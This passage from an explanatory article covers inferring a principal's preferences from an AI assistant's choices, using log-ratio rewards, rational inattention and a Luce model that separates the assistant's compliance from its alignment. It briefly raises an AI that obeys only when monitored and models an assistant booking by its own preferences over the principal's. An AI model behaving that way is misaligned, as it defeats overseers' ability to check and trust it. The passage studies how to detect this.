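The formula also requires positive probabilities. If the assistant would never book a Sunday meeting, the ratio for Sundays is undefined. If none of the principal's twenty meetings is at 3 p.m., the estimated log-ratio for 3 p.m. is minus infinity, even though a principal who followed the default exactly would produce the same record 36 percent of the time.

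### Implicit rewards in language models

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization, a widely used training method, on the inverted formula. People compare pairs of answers, and the usual model of these comparisons assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so Z cancels. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning to maximize it. Direct preference optimization instead adjusts the language model until β times its log-ratios, the "implicit reward", predict the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality under mild assumptions. The log-ratio form is the one with Z = 1 among rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt. The log-ratios in the table satisfy this condition, since 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × ⅓ + 0.05 × 3 = 1.

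Researchers still use the implicit reward. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to learn from programs that pass different sets of tests. The method ranks one program above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a test the other fails, the method leaves the pair unordered and does not force their scores to be equal.

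Any policy is optimal for its own log-ratio reward. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) notes this for fine-tuned models, including those trained on demonstrations. The formula will therefore fit whatever the principal does in a given situation, as long as the probabilities are positive, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the formula describes the principal. This matters less in direct preference optimization, because the comparisons supply separate evidence about the reward and the engineers choose the reference as part of the design. An assistant that applies the formula to demonstrations alone is making an assumption about how the principal came to act.

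### When the principal matches the default exactly

If the principal's probabilities equal the default's, every log-ratio is log 1 = 0 and the formula gives every action the same reward. Training a model on the principal's demonstrations doesn't help either. The standard method, maximum likelihood, raises the probability of the demonstrated actions. According to *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), this is equivalent to minimizing the model's divergence from the demonstrators' distribution, so a model that matches the demonstrators is already optimal.

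The expected update is then exactly zero. Each demonstration y moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇log π(y), the gradient of its log-probability, and the average over demonstrations from the same distribution is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) gives this short proof, and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists the same identity among its basic tools. In the scheduling example, suppose the model has an adjustable score for each slot and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. A demonstration at 9 a.m. raises the 9 a.m. score by 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, and any other demonstration lowers it by 0.80. When 80% of demonstrations are at 9 a.m., these changes cancel on average, because 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.20 × 0.80.

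They may not cancel in a finite sample. A principal who matches the default could easily book 9 a.m. for 84 of 100 meetings, which is one standard error above 80. A model that fits this record exactly would raise its probability of 9 a.m. to 0.84, and the formula would give a preference of 0.27β for 9 a.m. over the other slots, entirely because of chance.

*SWE-OPD* (2026) describes a method without this noise. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text and a teacher model scores each piece by the log-ratio between their probabilities. When the two models assign the same probabilities, the method's update is zero for every sample, not just on average. But the method requires the teacher's probability for every action, and a human demonstrator supplies only the actions.

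Another approach trains a model to tell human demonstrations from its own output. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a game between successive versions of the model, scored by β times their log-ratios. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced the method, proves that once the model matches the demonstrators, the current version is already the best. In a linear variant, according to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), the learned reward depends only on whether the demonstrators' probability is higher than, lower than or equal to the model's. For the table above, the reward would be zero for 9 a.m., the lowest allowed value for 11 a.m. and the highest for 3 p.m. A difference of 0.001 would count as much as one of 0.1, so when the probabilities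 nearly match, the reward would mostly reflect noise.

Comparisons can still be informative at this point. If the principal picks one of two drafts from the assistant, direct preference optimization raises the probability of that draft and lowers the other's, even when all the implicit rewards are zero. Unless the principal picks at random, these updates don't cancel out. Demonstrations that match the default provide no similar information. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes recovering the reward from demonstrations alone as impossible, and as harder than learning to act well.

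### What a flat reward means

A flat reward means that there is no reason to depart from the reference policy, which is different from indifference between actions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers this reading, and the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) develops it further. The reference policy acts as a prior belief, and the factor exp(r/β) acts as evidence that updates it. A flat reward favors no action over another, so the updated policy equals the prior. The reference policy may itself reflect many preferences. If the assistant learned to book mornings from thousands of people who like mornings, a principal who likes them equally well gets a flat reward.

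A zero reward can also result from missing data. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) train robots with a log-ratio reward that is positive for demonstrated actions and negative for other actions in the same states. They want the reward to be neutral in states the demonstrations never reached, so they design the policy to fall back on its reference there, which makes the reward zero. This is sensible for training a robot, but an assistant that treated those zeros as facts about the principal would mistake a lack of data for a principal who shares its default.

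A more serious problem is that the principal may never have started from the assistant's reference policy. Let h(y) be the principal's own baseline, meaning how the principal would act with no reason to favor any option. If the principal's behavior is proportional to h(y) exp(r(y)/β), the assistant's formula gives

β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) + β log(h(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

The second term on the right is an error that is zero only if the principal's baseline and the assistant's default have the same odds. The next table shows what three baselines would imply about a principal who exactly matches the assistant's default of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, again with β = 1.

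| Principal's baseline (9 a.m., 11 a.m., 3 p.m.) | Reward of 11 a.m. minus 9 a.m. | Reward of 3 p.m. minus 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 (the assistant's default) | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ (no habit) | −1.7 | −2.8 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 (a strong habit of 9 a.m.) | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The principal in the second row strongly prefers 9 a.m. The one in the third row would rather meet later but usually follows habit. Any reward function r fits the bookings if the baseline is proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/β). Unless the assistant knows something about the baseline, the formula doesn't identify even the order of the rewards, no matter how many bookings there are.

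The assistant's default is sometimes a plausible baseline. If the assistant fills in a slot that the principal can edit, the principal starts from the assistant's proposal, although leaving the slot unchanged may show acceptance more than preference, as a later section discusses. But the principal made the two hundred bookings in the original example without the assistant, so nothing connects them to the probabilities inside a model that the principal may never have used.

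### When the two almost match

Suppose now that the assistant does have the right baseline, and that the principal departs from it only slightly. The assistant books 9 a.m. with probability 0.80 and wants to know whether the principal's rate is also 0.80 or is 0.82. Each 9 a.m. booking multiplies the odds in favor of 0.82 by 0.82/0.80, or 1.025. Each other booking multiplies them by 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. If the true rate is 0.82, the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of

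0.82 log(0.82/0.80) + 0.18 log(0.18/0.20) ≈ 0.02025 − 0.01896 ≈ 0.00128

per booking. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in the same way, as the mean of the log-likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds, the assistant needs a total of log 20, or about 3.0, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Dividing 3.0 by 0.00128 gives about 2,300 demonstrations. At two hundred meetings a year, the principal would need almost twelve years to supply them.

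Even that is only an average. After 2,300 bookings, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2.4. The odds would still be below 20 to 1 for around half of all principals with a rate of 0.82, and would favor the wrong answer for about one in nine. It would take about 6,300 bookings for the odds to reach 20 to 1 for nine in ten of these principals.

| Principal's rate of 9 a.m. bookings | Divergence from a default of 0.80 | Demonstrations for average log-odds of log 20 |
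|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.00032 | 9,500 |
| 0.82 | 0.00128 | 2,300 |
| 0.85 | 0.0084 | 360 |
| 0.90 | 0.037 | 82 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, as in the bound by Chambers and colleagues in the previous section. The number depends on the divergence between the full policies, not on how often each takes the most common action. In the first example of this section, the principal and the assistant booked 9 a.m. equally often, but the divergence was 0.11, so 27 demonstrations would be enough on average. An assistant that recorded only whether each meeting was at 9 a.m. would never detect the difference.

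Ignoring the preferences that are hardest to detect does little harm as long as the situation stays the same. The objective at the start of this section equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), so following the default instead of the best policy lowers it by β KL(π₀ ‖ π*). For a rate of 0.82, that is about 0.0013β per booking. But the reward gap behind the difference is 0.13β, which can be large if β is large. A principal who hates rearranging the calendar may rarely depart from a default and still care a good deal about the hour. That preference would start to matter if new software made rearranging easy.

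Small errors in the reference also matter. An assistant that records its own default as 0.80 when it is really 0.82 would infer a preference in a principal who has none. Such errors do occur. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that the software that generates a language model's text can assign different probabilities from the software that trains it, even with identical parameters. Zhang's method therefore uses the probabilities the system logged when it generated the text. An assistant can keep such a log of its own choices, but it has none for the principal's baseline.

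Scherer and colleagues seem to have encountered this problem in practice. They fine-tuned pi-0.5, a large robot-control model, on demonstrations and froze it. They first trained a small policy to predict the correction that would turn the large model's action into the demonstrated one. The reward they derived from that policy worked poorly, which they attribute to the small policy having learned the large model's approximation errors instead of the demonstrated behavior. They got better results when the small policy learned the whole demonstrated action and the robot averaged the two models' outputs. The final method succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. When a default already reproduces most of what the demonstrator did, the remainder may be more informative about the default's flaws than about the demonstrator.

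### Defaults that come from limited attention

The formula has older sources in economics and control theory, where researchers had to say what the default was for a human or a physical system. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider a person who must choose between actions without knowing their payoffs. The person has prior beliefs and can learn more, but learning is costly. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask. The person decides what to learn, and then picks the action that looks best. The probability of choosing action i when the true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on is

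Pᵢ = P⁰ᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ).

This is the reference-policy formula with λ in place of β. The reference P⁰ᵢ is the person's overall probability of choosing action i, averaged over the payoffs the person thinks possible. It depends on the person's beliefs and on how hard it is to get information, and it results from the person trying to choose well. If the actions look alike in advance, every P⁰ᵢ is the same and the formula reduces to the standard noise model.

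Suppose 9 a.m. is the better slot on 70 percent of days and 3 p.m. on the rest, and that getting the better slot is worth λ. In the model, the principal then books 9 a.m. on 93 percent of days: 97 percent of the days when it is better and 84 percent of the others. If 9 a.m. is better on 75 percent of days, the principal stops checking which slot is better, and the record contains only 9 a.m. bookings, although 3 p.m. was better on a quarter of the days.

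This behavior doesn't depart from P⁰ at all, but the principal isn't indifferent, because the default itself reflects a belief that 9 a.m. is usually better. If the assistant's default is also 9 a.m., their agreement shows at most that the principal expects 9 a.m. to be better on average. It doesn't show what the principal would want on a particular day after looking at the calendar.

Matějka and McKay also show how to test their formula without knowing the payoffs or the beliefs. The relative odds of two actions must not change when only a third action's consequences change. If two actions lead to the same consequence, their relative odds must not depend on what that consequence is. If the person sometimes takes at least three of the actions, the formula fits if and only if both conditions hold.

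The second condition can be used to measure the baseline. On days when two slots would work out equally well, the payoffs cancel and the odds between them equal the ratio of their P⁰ values. An assistant that could identify those days afterwards could estimate the principal's own default from them, provided the principal didn't know in advance which days they were. The estimate might not carry over to a different menu, because adding an option changes what is worth learning and, in this model, can even make the principal more likely to choose an existing option.

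### Defaults that come from physics

In control theory, the reference is what a system does when nobody controls it, which Todorov (2009) calls the passive dynamics in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. A controller can change the probabilities of the next state, but it incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the passive dynamics, in addition to a penalty for being in undesirable states. In Todorov's simplest example, the controller can bias a fair coin, and the penalty is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27 rather than 0, because the divergence penalty for removing heads entirely would be too large.

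An observer who knows that the coin was fair can recover the cost, because the log-odds of 0.27 against 0.73 are −1. An observer who sees the same behavior but believes that the coin naturally lands heads 27 percent of the time would conclude that the controller doesn't care.

Todorov also gives an example in which an agent walks through a network toward a goal, and its passive dynamics are a random walk. At one point all the available paths are equally good, so the best action is to follow the random walk exactly. Here a flat reward does mean indifference between the next steps, because a random walk has no preferences built into it. It doesn't mean indifference about reaching the goal, which still takes several costly steps. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same kind of cost to model human and animal planning, and there too the cost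 is zero only if the agent follows its default exactly.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, infer costs from observed behavior. Many cost functions can explain the same behavior in ordinary decision problems, but in linearly solvable ones the behavior determines the cost function if the observer supplies the passive dynamics. They mention learning the passive dynamics from data only as possible future work that would need further assumptions.

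Dvijotham and Todorov also show that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, amounts to assuming uniform passive dynamics. They consider this particularly problematic for physical systems, which often move in characteristic ways without any control. An observer who made that assumption about a falling pendulum would infer a preference for being at the bottom.

An engineer can derive a pendulum's passive dynamics from the laws of mechanics, but a living subject's passive dynamics have to be measured. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* uses as its default the movements of naive mice, which do not yet know the location of the platform they are looking for. The researchers could observe the mice before the animals had any reason to go to one place over another. An assistant can rarely observe its principal at such a stage, because the principal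 had preferences about meetings long before the assistant started keeping records.

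## Separating the principal's preferences from the assistant's own

The log-ratios in the previous section compare the principal's bookings with what the assistant would have booked, so computing them requires two separate records. Once the assistant books meetings on the principal's behalf, some bookings in its record may follow the principal's preferences and others the assistant's own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, works out when an observer can separate the two sets of preferences.

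### Compliance and alignment

Suleymanov assumes that people choose by the Luce rule. Each option x has a positive utility u(x), and someone who faces a menu S chooses x with probability

p(x, S) = u(x)/u(S),

where u(S) is the total utility of everything on the menu. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number changes nothing. The rule is the noise model from the first section in different notation.

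Under the Luce rule, the odds of choosing x over y are u(x)/u(y), regardless of which other options are available. Economists call this property the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA). If a principal picks 9 a.m. three times for every two times they pick 11 a.m., adding a 3 p.m. slot may make them pick both less often, but the odds between the two must stay at three to two.

The assistant, left to itself, follows a Luce rule with a different utility v, and would choose x with probability q(x, S) = v(x)/v(S). When it acts for the principal, it chooses x with probability

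a(x, S) = α p(x, S) + (1 − α) q(x, S).

Suleymanov calls this the Luce Alignment Model. The number α is the assistant's compliance, the probability that it follows the principal's preferences instead of its own. Alignment is the similarity between u and v.

The assistant books as the principal would if it is either fully compliant or fully aligned. If it is fully compliant (α = 1), its own utility never affects a booking. If it is fully aligned (v is proportional to u), it can ignore the principal and still choose each slot with the same probability as the principal would.

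The model holds u fixed, but the difference between an assistant with α = 1 and one that is merely aligned matters when the principal's preferences change. If the principal has a child and starts to prefer afternoons, the assistant with α = 1 switches to afternoons, while the aligned one keeps booking mornings. The aligned assistant does better when the principal's preferences stay the same but the assistant loses access to them, because its own preferences still suit the principal.

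### Why a mixture violates IIA

Suleymanov illustrates the model with three options, which we can call 9 a.m., 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. The principal's utilities are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the assistant's are 1, 2 and 3, and α is 1/2. The table lists the resulting probabilities in the same order.

| Free slots | Principal | Assistant's own rule | Assistant's actual bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 11 and 3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
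| 9 and 11 | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| 9 and 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 11 and 3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/5, 3/5 | 8/15, 7/15 |

When all three slots are free, the assistant books each a third of the time and looks indifferent, although its bookings mix two opposite rankings. The other rows show a problem with the indifference explanation, because the odds of booking 9 a.m. over 11 a.m. fall from 1 to 7/8 when 3 p.m. is unavailable.

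The odds change because the two rules gave 3 p.m. different probabilities. The principal's rule gave it only 1/6, so removing it multiplies the probabilities of the other two slots by 6/5. The assistant's own rule gave it 1/2, so under that rule the other two probabilities double. The assistant's own rule therefore has more influence on the remaining odds, and it favors 11 a.m.

Removing 11 a.m. instead leaves the odds of 9 a.m. over 3 p.m. unchanged, because 11 a.m. had a probability of 1/3 under both rules and so removing it doesn't change the balance between them. A mixture can thus satisfy IIA for some pairs and menus, but it satisfies IIA for all of them only if α is 0 or 1, or if u and v are proportional.

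### Recovering compliance and the assistant's utility

Suppose an observer sees the first and last columns of the table, which show the principal's own choices and the assistant's bookings. Suleymanov calls this the laboratory setting. The principal's utilities follow from the odds. With u(9) set to 1, the first row gives u(11) = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and u(3) = (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

To find α, Suleymanov measures how far the assistant's choices depart from IIA. For two slots x and y and two menus S and T that contain both, the own instability is

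Δ = a(x, S) a(y, T) − a(y, S) a(x, T).

It is zero if the odds of x over y are the same on both menus. The composite instability makes the same kind of comparison between the two parties, using the assistant's choices on one menu and the principal's on the other:

Φ = a(x, S) p(y, T) + p(x, S) a(y, T) − a(y, S) p(x, T) − p(y, S) a(x, T).

The compliance is then

α = Δ/Φ.

To see why, we can replace each a in Δ with αp + (1 − α)q and multiply out. The terms that involve only p or only q cancel because p and q each satisfy IIA. This leaves α(1 − α)M, where M is the composite instability between p and q. The same substitution turns Φ into (1 − α)M, so Δ/Φ = α.

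In the example, let x be 9 a.m. and y be 11 a.m., let S be the full menu and let T contain only these two slots. Then

Δ = 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45,

Φ = 1/3 × 2/5 + 1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 3/5 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 2/45,

so α = 1/2. Comparing 11 a.m. with 3 p.m. gives −1/45 and −2/45, and again α = 1/2. The pair of 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. is no use here, since its odds don't change.

Once α is known, the observer can subtract the principal's part from the assistant's bookings:

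q(x, S) = (a(x, S) − α p(x, S))/(1 − α).

On the full menu this gives (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/6 for 9 a.m., (1/3 − 1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 for 11 a.m. and (1/3 − 1/12)/(1/2) = 1/2 for 3 p.m. The assistant's utilities are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, so its ranking is the reverse of the principal's.

The data can also contradict the model. Suleymanov proves that the model fits a pair of records exactly when five conditions hold. All the probabilities must be positive, and the principal's choices must satisfy IIA. The ratio Δ/Φ must be the same for every pair and every two menus, and must lie between 0 and 1. The assistant must choose each option more often than α times the principal's rate, because otherwise the subtraction would leave a probability of zero or less. Together, these conditions imply that the assistant's own rule satisfies IIA, so this doesn't need a separate condition.

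The positivity condition excludes an assistant that always books the same slot from a given menu. Its choices have no odds to compare.

### When the assistant and the principal choose alike

If the assistant's bookings match the principal's choices on every menu, both Δ and Φ are zero and the formula for α becomes 0/0. The observer still recovers u from the principal's own choices, but the assistant may be fully compliant with any v, or fully aligned with any α. A larger sample would not distinguish these cases.

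The reference-policy formula would assign this principal a flat reward, but the Luce rule recovers u from the principal's choice odds alone, as long as habit doesn't affect the choices and the principal has chosen from enough menus.

In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) describes a similar difficulty for a company that sees only what AI agents buy. Two customers ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices the same hotel is best for both. The hotel can't tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links, even though both agents did their jobs perfectly.

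Gupta tested how much can be learned from such records by sending 4,800 requests to two small OpenAI models, which chose products for simulated customers with known preferences. The logs recorded the type of product and, in some analyses, one of three contexts, but not the full menu. Gupta used these logs to compute 36 ranges for how much more the customers would value one investment than the other. All 36 included zero, so none showed which investment was better. The results were no better with a simulated agent that always made the best choice. The experiment can't separate the effect of missing information from the effects of cautious statistics and limited data.

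A follow-up in which the models also reported each customer's most important preference settled three of nine comparisons per model. A simple program that read the preference straight from the request settled seven of nine. Suleymanov's method requires knowing what else the assistant could have chosen, which Gupta's logs left out. The method could not be applied, for example, to a calendar that records each booking but not which other slots were free.

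### When only the assistant's choices are on record

A principal who has delegated all scheduling may leave no choices of their own to observe. Suleymanov calls this the field setting, where identifying the principal's preferences depends on whether the assistant's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

If they do, a single utility function *w* describes every booking. It may belong to a principal whom the assistant always obeys, or to an assistant that the principal doesn't influence, or the two may share it. In the second case, *u* could be anything, so we can learn nothing from the record about what the principal wants. Choices that look perfectly coherent may therefore be the least informative about the principal's preferences.

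If the choices violate IIA, the violations contain enough information to recover both utilities in almost all cases, provided there are at least four options. Call them A, B, C and D, and set the utility of A to 1 in both functions. To find the utility of B, make a guess κ and compute

g(S) = κ a(A, S) − a(B, S)

for menus S that contain A and B. If κ equals u(B), the principal's part cancels, because the principal chooses B exactly u(B) times as often as A. Only the assistant's own part remains, and it is proportional to 1/v(S). So 1/g(S) is proportional to v(S), which is just a sum of the utilities on the menu. Sums of this kind must satisfy v(ABCD) + v(AB) = v(ABC) + v(ABD), so a correct guess must satisfy

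1/g(ABCD) + 1/g(AB) = 1/g(ABC) + 1/g(ABD).

A guess equal to v(B) works too, with the roles of the two parties reversed.

In Suleymanov's second example, u = (1, 2, 4, 5), v = (1, 4/5, 2/5, 1/5) and α = 3/4. For κ = 2, the four reciprocals are 8, 6, 22/3 and 20/3, and both sides add up to 14. But clearing the fractions gives a cubic equation whose solutions are 2, 4/5 and 263/196 (about 1.34). To eliminate the third solution, which is spurious, the observer works out which α each pair of solutions implies, and does the same for C and D. The correct pair for B implies 3/4 or 1/4, while pairing 2 with 1.34 implies about 0.41 or 0.59. Only 3/4 and 1/4 are possible for all three options.

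The observer still can't choose between those two values. A record from an assistant that follows u three quarters of the time is identical to one from an assistant that follows v three quarters of the time, and the observer can't tell from the record which utility is the principal's. Suleymanov's theorem therefore recovers the utilities only up to a swap of labels. The observer can learn how much the principal and the assistant disagree, but not whether the assistant usually follows the principal's preferences or its own.

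A little outside evidence can settle which utility is the principal's and which is the assistant's. In this example, a principal with utility u would choose D over A five times out of six, and one with utility v would do so once in six. A single choice by the principal between A and D favors one labeling by 5 to 1, and two matching choices favor it by 25 to 1.

Suleymanov also proposes comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in the field, because a sophisticated AI might obey only when monitored. If the principal's preferences stayed the same, the labels would not be an obstacle to this comparison, since the laboratory data would already identify which utility is the principal's.

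### What "generic" leaves out

The field result belongs to an older line of work on mixtures, in which the two utilities usually represent two types of customer. It holds "generically", meaning that the parameter values for which it fails have a total volume of zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define the term this way in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* and prove that a mixture of two Luce rules is generically identifiable, up to the order of the two, from menus of three if there are at least four options, or from pairs alone if there are at least five.

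With only three options, identification can fail even when α is known. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, explains that Chierichetti and co-authors had already shown that three options are always enough for an equal mixture. For unequal mixtures, Tang shows that failures occur only on a set of negligible size. Tang also gives a method to estimate the utilities from a finite sample, but it requires a known mixing weight, and Tang found no clear way to estimate that weight efficiently. In Suleymanov's model, this weight is the compliance, which the observer usually wants to find out.

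Identification fails on a set of parameters that includes the case u = v. Developers try to make assistants that want what their users want, so a successful assistant will be close to this case. This makes the set hard to ignore even though it has zero volume, because the parameters are not drawn at random.

### Near agreement

When u and v are close but not equal, the theorems apply, but the data needed can be enormous. Suleymanov's formula for the composite instability between the two rules, written as a product of two factors, shows why:

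M = G · H, where G = u(x)v(y) − u(y)v(x) and H = 1/(u(S)v(T)) − 1/(u(T)v(S)).

We can write each of the assistant's utilities as v(i) = u(i)(1 + ε d(i)), where d describes the pattern of disagreement and ε its size. G and H are both zero when ε = 0 and roughly proportional to ε when it is small. Their product is therefore roughly proportional to ε² for small ε, and so is the IIA violation Δ = α(1 − α)M.

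Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of choices. If ε is halved, Δ falls to a quarter, so the sampling error must also fall to a quarter to stay the same size relative to Δ. That takes about 16 times as many choices. This is a calculation from the model, not one of its theorems, and it assumes that the gap is already small.

Separating the two parties' preferences takes many bookings even when the gap between them is large. In the three-slot example, the parties have opposite rankings, yet Δ is only 1/45. An observer who used only the full menu and the menu of 9 and 11 would need about 2,200 bookings from each for Δ to be two standard errors from zero. At two hundred meetings a year, that would take 22 years. If we halve the gap by taking the square root of every ratio v/u, the requirement rises to about 51,000 bookings from each menu, 23 times as many. When the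 initial gap is smaller, halving it multiplies the requirement by a factor closer to 16.

Noticing that the assistant differs from the principal at all is much easier. If the principal's probabilities are known, about 30 bookings from the full menu give average odds of 20 to 1 that the assistant follows a different rule. As in the previous section, halving a small gap only quadruples the number of bookings needed.

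The two tasks differ because, for small gaps, the assistant's choices differ from the principal's in proportion to (1 − α)ε. An assistant that defers half the time and has a gap of ε therefore looks almost the same as one that never defers and has a gap of ε/2. Only the much smaller IIA violations distinguish them. Without the principal's choices, the problem is harder still, because to a first approximation the violations then reveal only the product α(1 − α)ε².

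### If compliance depends on the menu

The formula for α requires the assistant to be equally compliant on every menu. Suppose that in the three-slot example the assistant still defers half the time when all three slots are free, but 60 percent of the time when only two are. It then books 9 a.m. with probability 37/75 when 9 and 11 are free. The own instability falls from 1/45 to 1/225 and the composite instability from 2/45 to 1/45, so the formula gives α = 0.2. If the assistant deferred 62.5 percent of the time on that menu, the violation would disappear for this pair and the formula would give 0, so a small increase in compliance would make the assistant look completely disobedient.

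The requirement that Δ/Φ be constant offers some protection. With 60 percent compliance on all the two-slot menus, Δ/Φ is 0.69 for the pair of 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. and 1 for the pair of 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., so the observer would have to reject the model. But each ratio depends on small differences between probabilities, and the observer might need thousands of bookings to notice that the ratios differ.

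The part of the record that doesn't follow u may not reflect the assistant's own preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that an AI agent may go wrong because people can't fully explain what they want. In its experiment, people wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and then chose from similar lotteries themselves. On average, an agent given their past choices served them better than one given their instructions, although results varied a lot between people. Applied to such data, Suleymanov's model would attribute to v everything the instructions failed to convey. An engineer who then tried to retrain the assistant's "own preferences" would not be fixing the actual problem, which is the incomplete instructions.

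### Near-duplicates and the Luce rule

Economists have known since 1960 that the Luce rule fails for options that are nearly the same. In the standard example, based on an argument by Gerard Debreu, a traveler is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If a blue bus starts to run on the same route, the Luce rule predicts a probability of one third for each option. But the traveler would probably still take the car half the time and split the other half evenly between the buses. The odds of the car over the red bus would then rise from 1 to 2, which violates IIA.

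Under the Luce Alignment Model, this failure can look like a second set of preferences. Suppose an assistant with a single set of preferences is torn between morning and afternoon, and a calendar offers 9:00, 9:05 and 3 p.m. It books 3 p.m. half the time, whether one or both of the morning slots are free. The record would be practically the same if the choices were a half-and-half mixture of a principal who almost always wants mornings and an assistant that almost always wants afternoons. If the observer also had the principal's own choices and they showed the same pattern, the observer could reject the model, because the principal would violate IIA too. In the field setting, the observer doesn't have those choices and so can't make this check.

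Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured the size of such effects in a commercial AI system that returns a probability for each option on a list. They made about 300,000 calls to it, mostly asking it to classify customers' requests. For each text, they compared the odds of the right label over its strongest rival before and after adding a third label. Every kind of addition changed the odds. The typical systematic shift in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, even though an unrelated label received at most 0.1 percent of the probability.

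In the three-slot example, the principal and the assistant have opposite rankings, but removing 3 p.m. changes the log-odds of 9 a.m. over 11 a.m. by only 0.13. This IIA violation is smaller than the one a classifier produces when someone adds an irrelevant label. Nobody would attribute the classifier's shifts to a conflict between two sets of preferences, so without other evidence, an observer shouldn't attribute shifts of this size in an assistant's bookings to one either.

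To test the bus example, Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Under the Luce rule, the right label's probability should have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.64. The paraphrase drew mainly from the original wording's probability but remained less likely than it. Treating the two wordings as a single option would still have left a shift of 0.11 in the log-odds, almost as large as the signal in the three-slot example.

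Asking the system a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the shifts but lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. A designer can therefore make a system satisfy IIA by scoring each option separately. IIA is then a property of the scoring method and doesn't show whose preferences the scores represent.

Other language models show similar violations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered twelve models a choice between two investments and then added a third that was worse than both. On an index where 1 means the odds did not change, the models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Even a score of 0.920 corresponds to a shift of about 0.16 in the log-odds. The largest violations tended to occur in models that also favored an option because of its position in the list, another cause that has nothing to do with a principal.

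### Mixtures that come from pooling

Choices can also violate IIA when an observer pools them from different situations. A principal may want client calls in the morning and staff meetings in the afternoon, and follow the Luce rule for each. If the log doesn't record the type of meeting, the pooled choices are a mixture of two Luce rules, and both utilities are the principal's.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this effect when four language models judged answers written by other models. Each menu had three answers, with the third from either a close relative of one of the other two models or an unrelated model of similar strength. In results combined across prompts, the close relative took votes mainly from the model it was related to, and the log-odds shifted by 0.10. Within each prompt, the average shift was only 0.03, with a margin of error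 that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so part of the combined shift probably came from differences between prompts.

An observer can reduce this problem by grouping similar situations and analyzing each group separately, but each group then contains fewer choices, and the method already needs thousands. A full check of IIA is impractical for long menus. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives.

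An assistant also may not have a single v to recover. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one utility ranking per topic to the pairwise choices of seven language models, and these rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of choices not used in the fitting. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the remaining inconsistencies are not just noise around one ranking, and that several rankings together predict the choices better. The two findings are compatible, since a single ranking can predict most choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. But predicting most choices is not enough for the Luce Alignment Model, which identifies compliance from small changes in the odds. An assistant with several rankings of its own could produce those changes without taking the principal's preferences into account.

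## Inferring preferences when people accept a preset option

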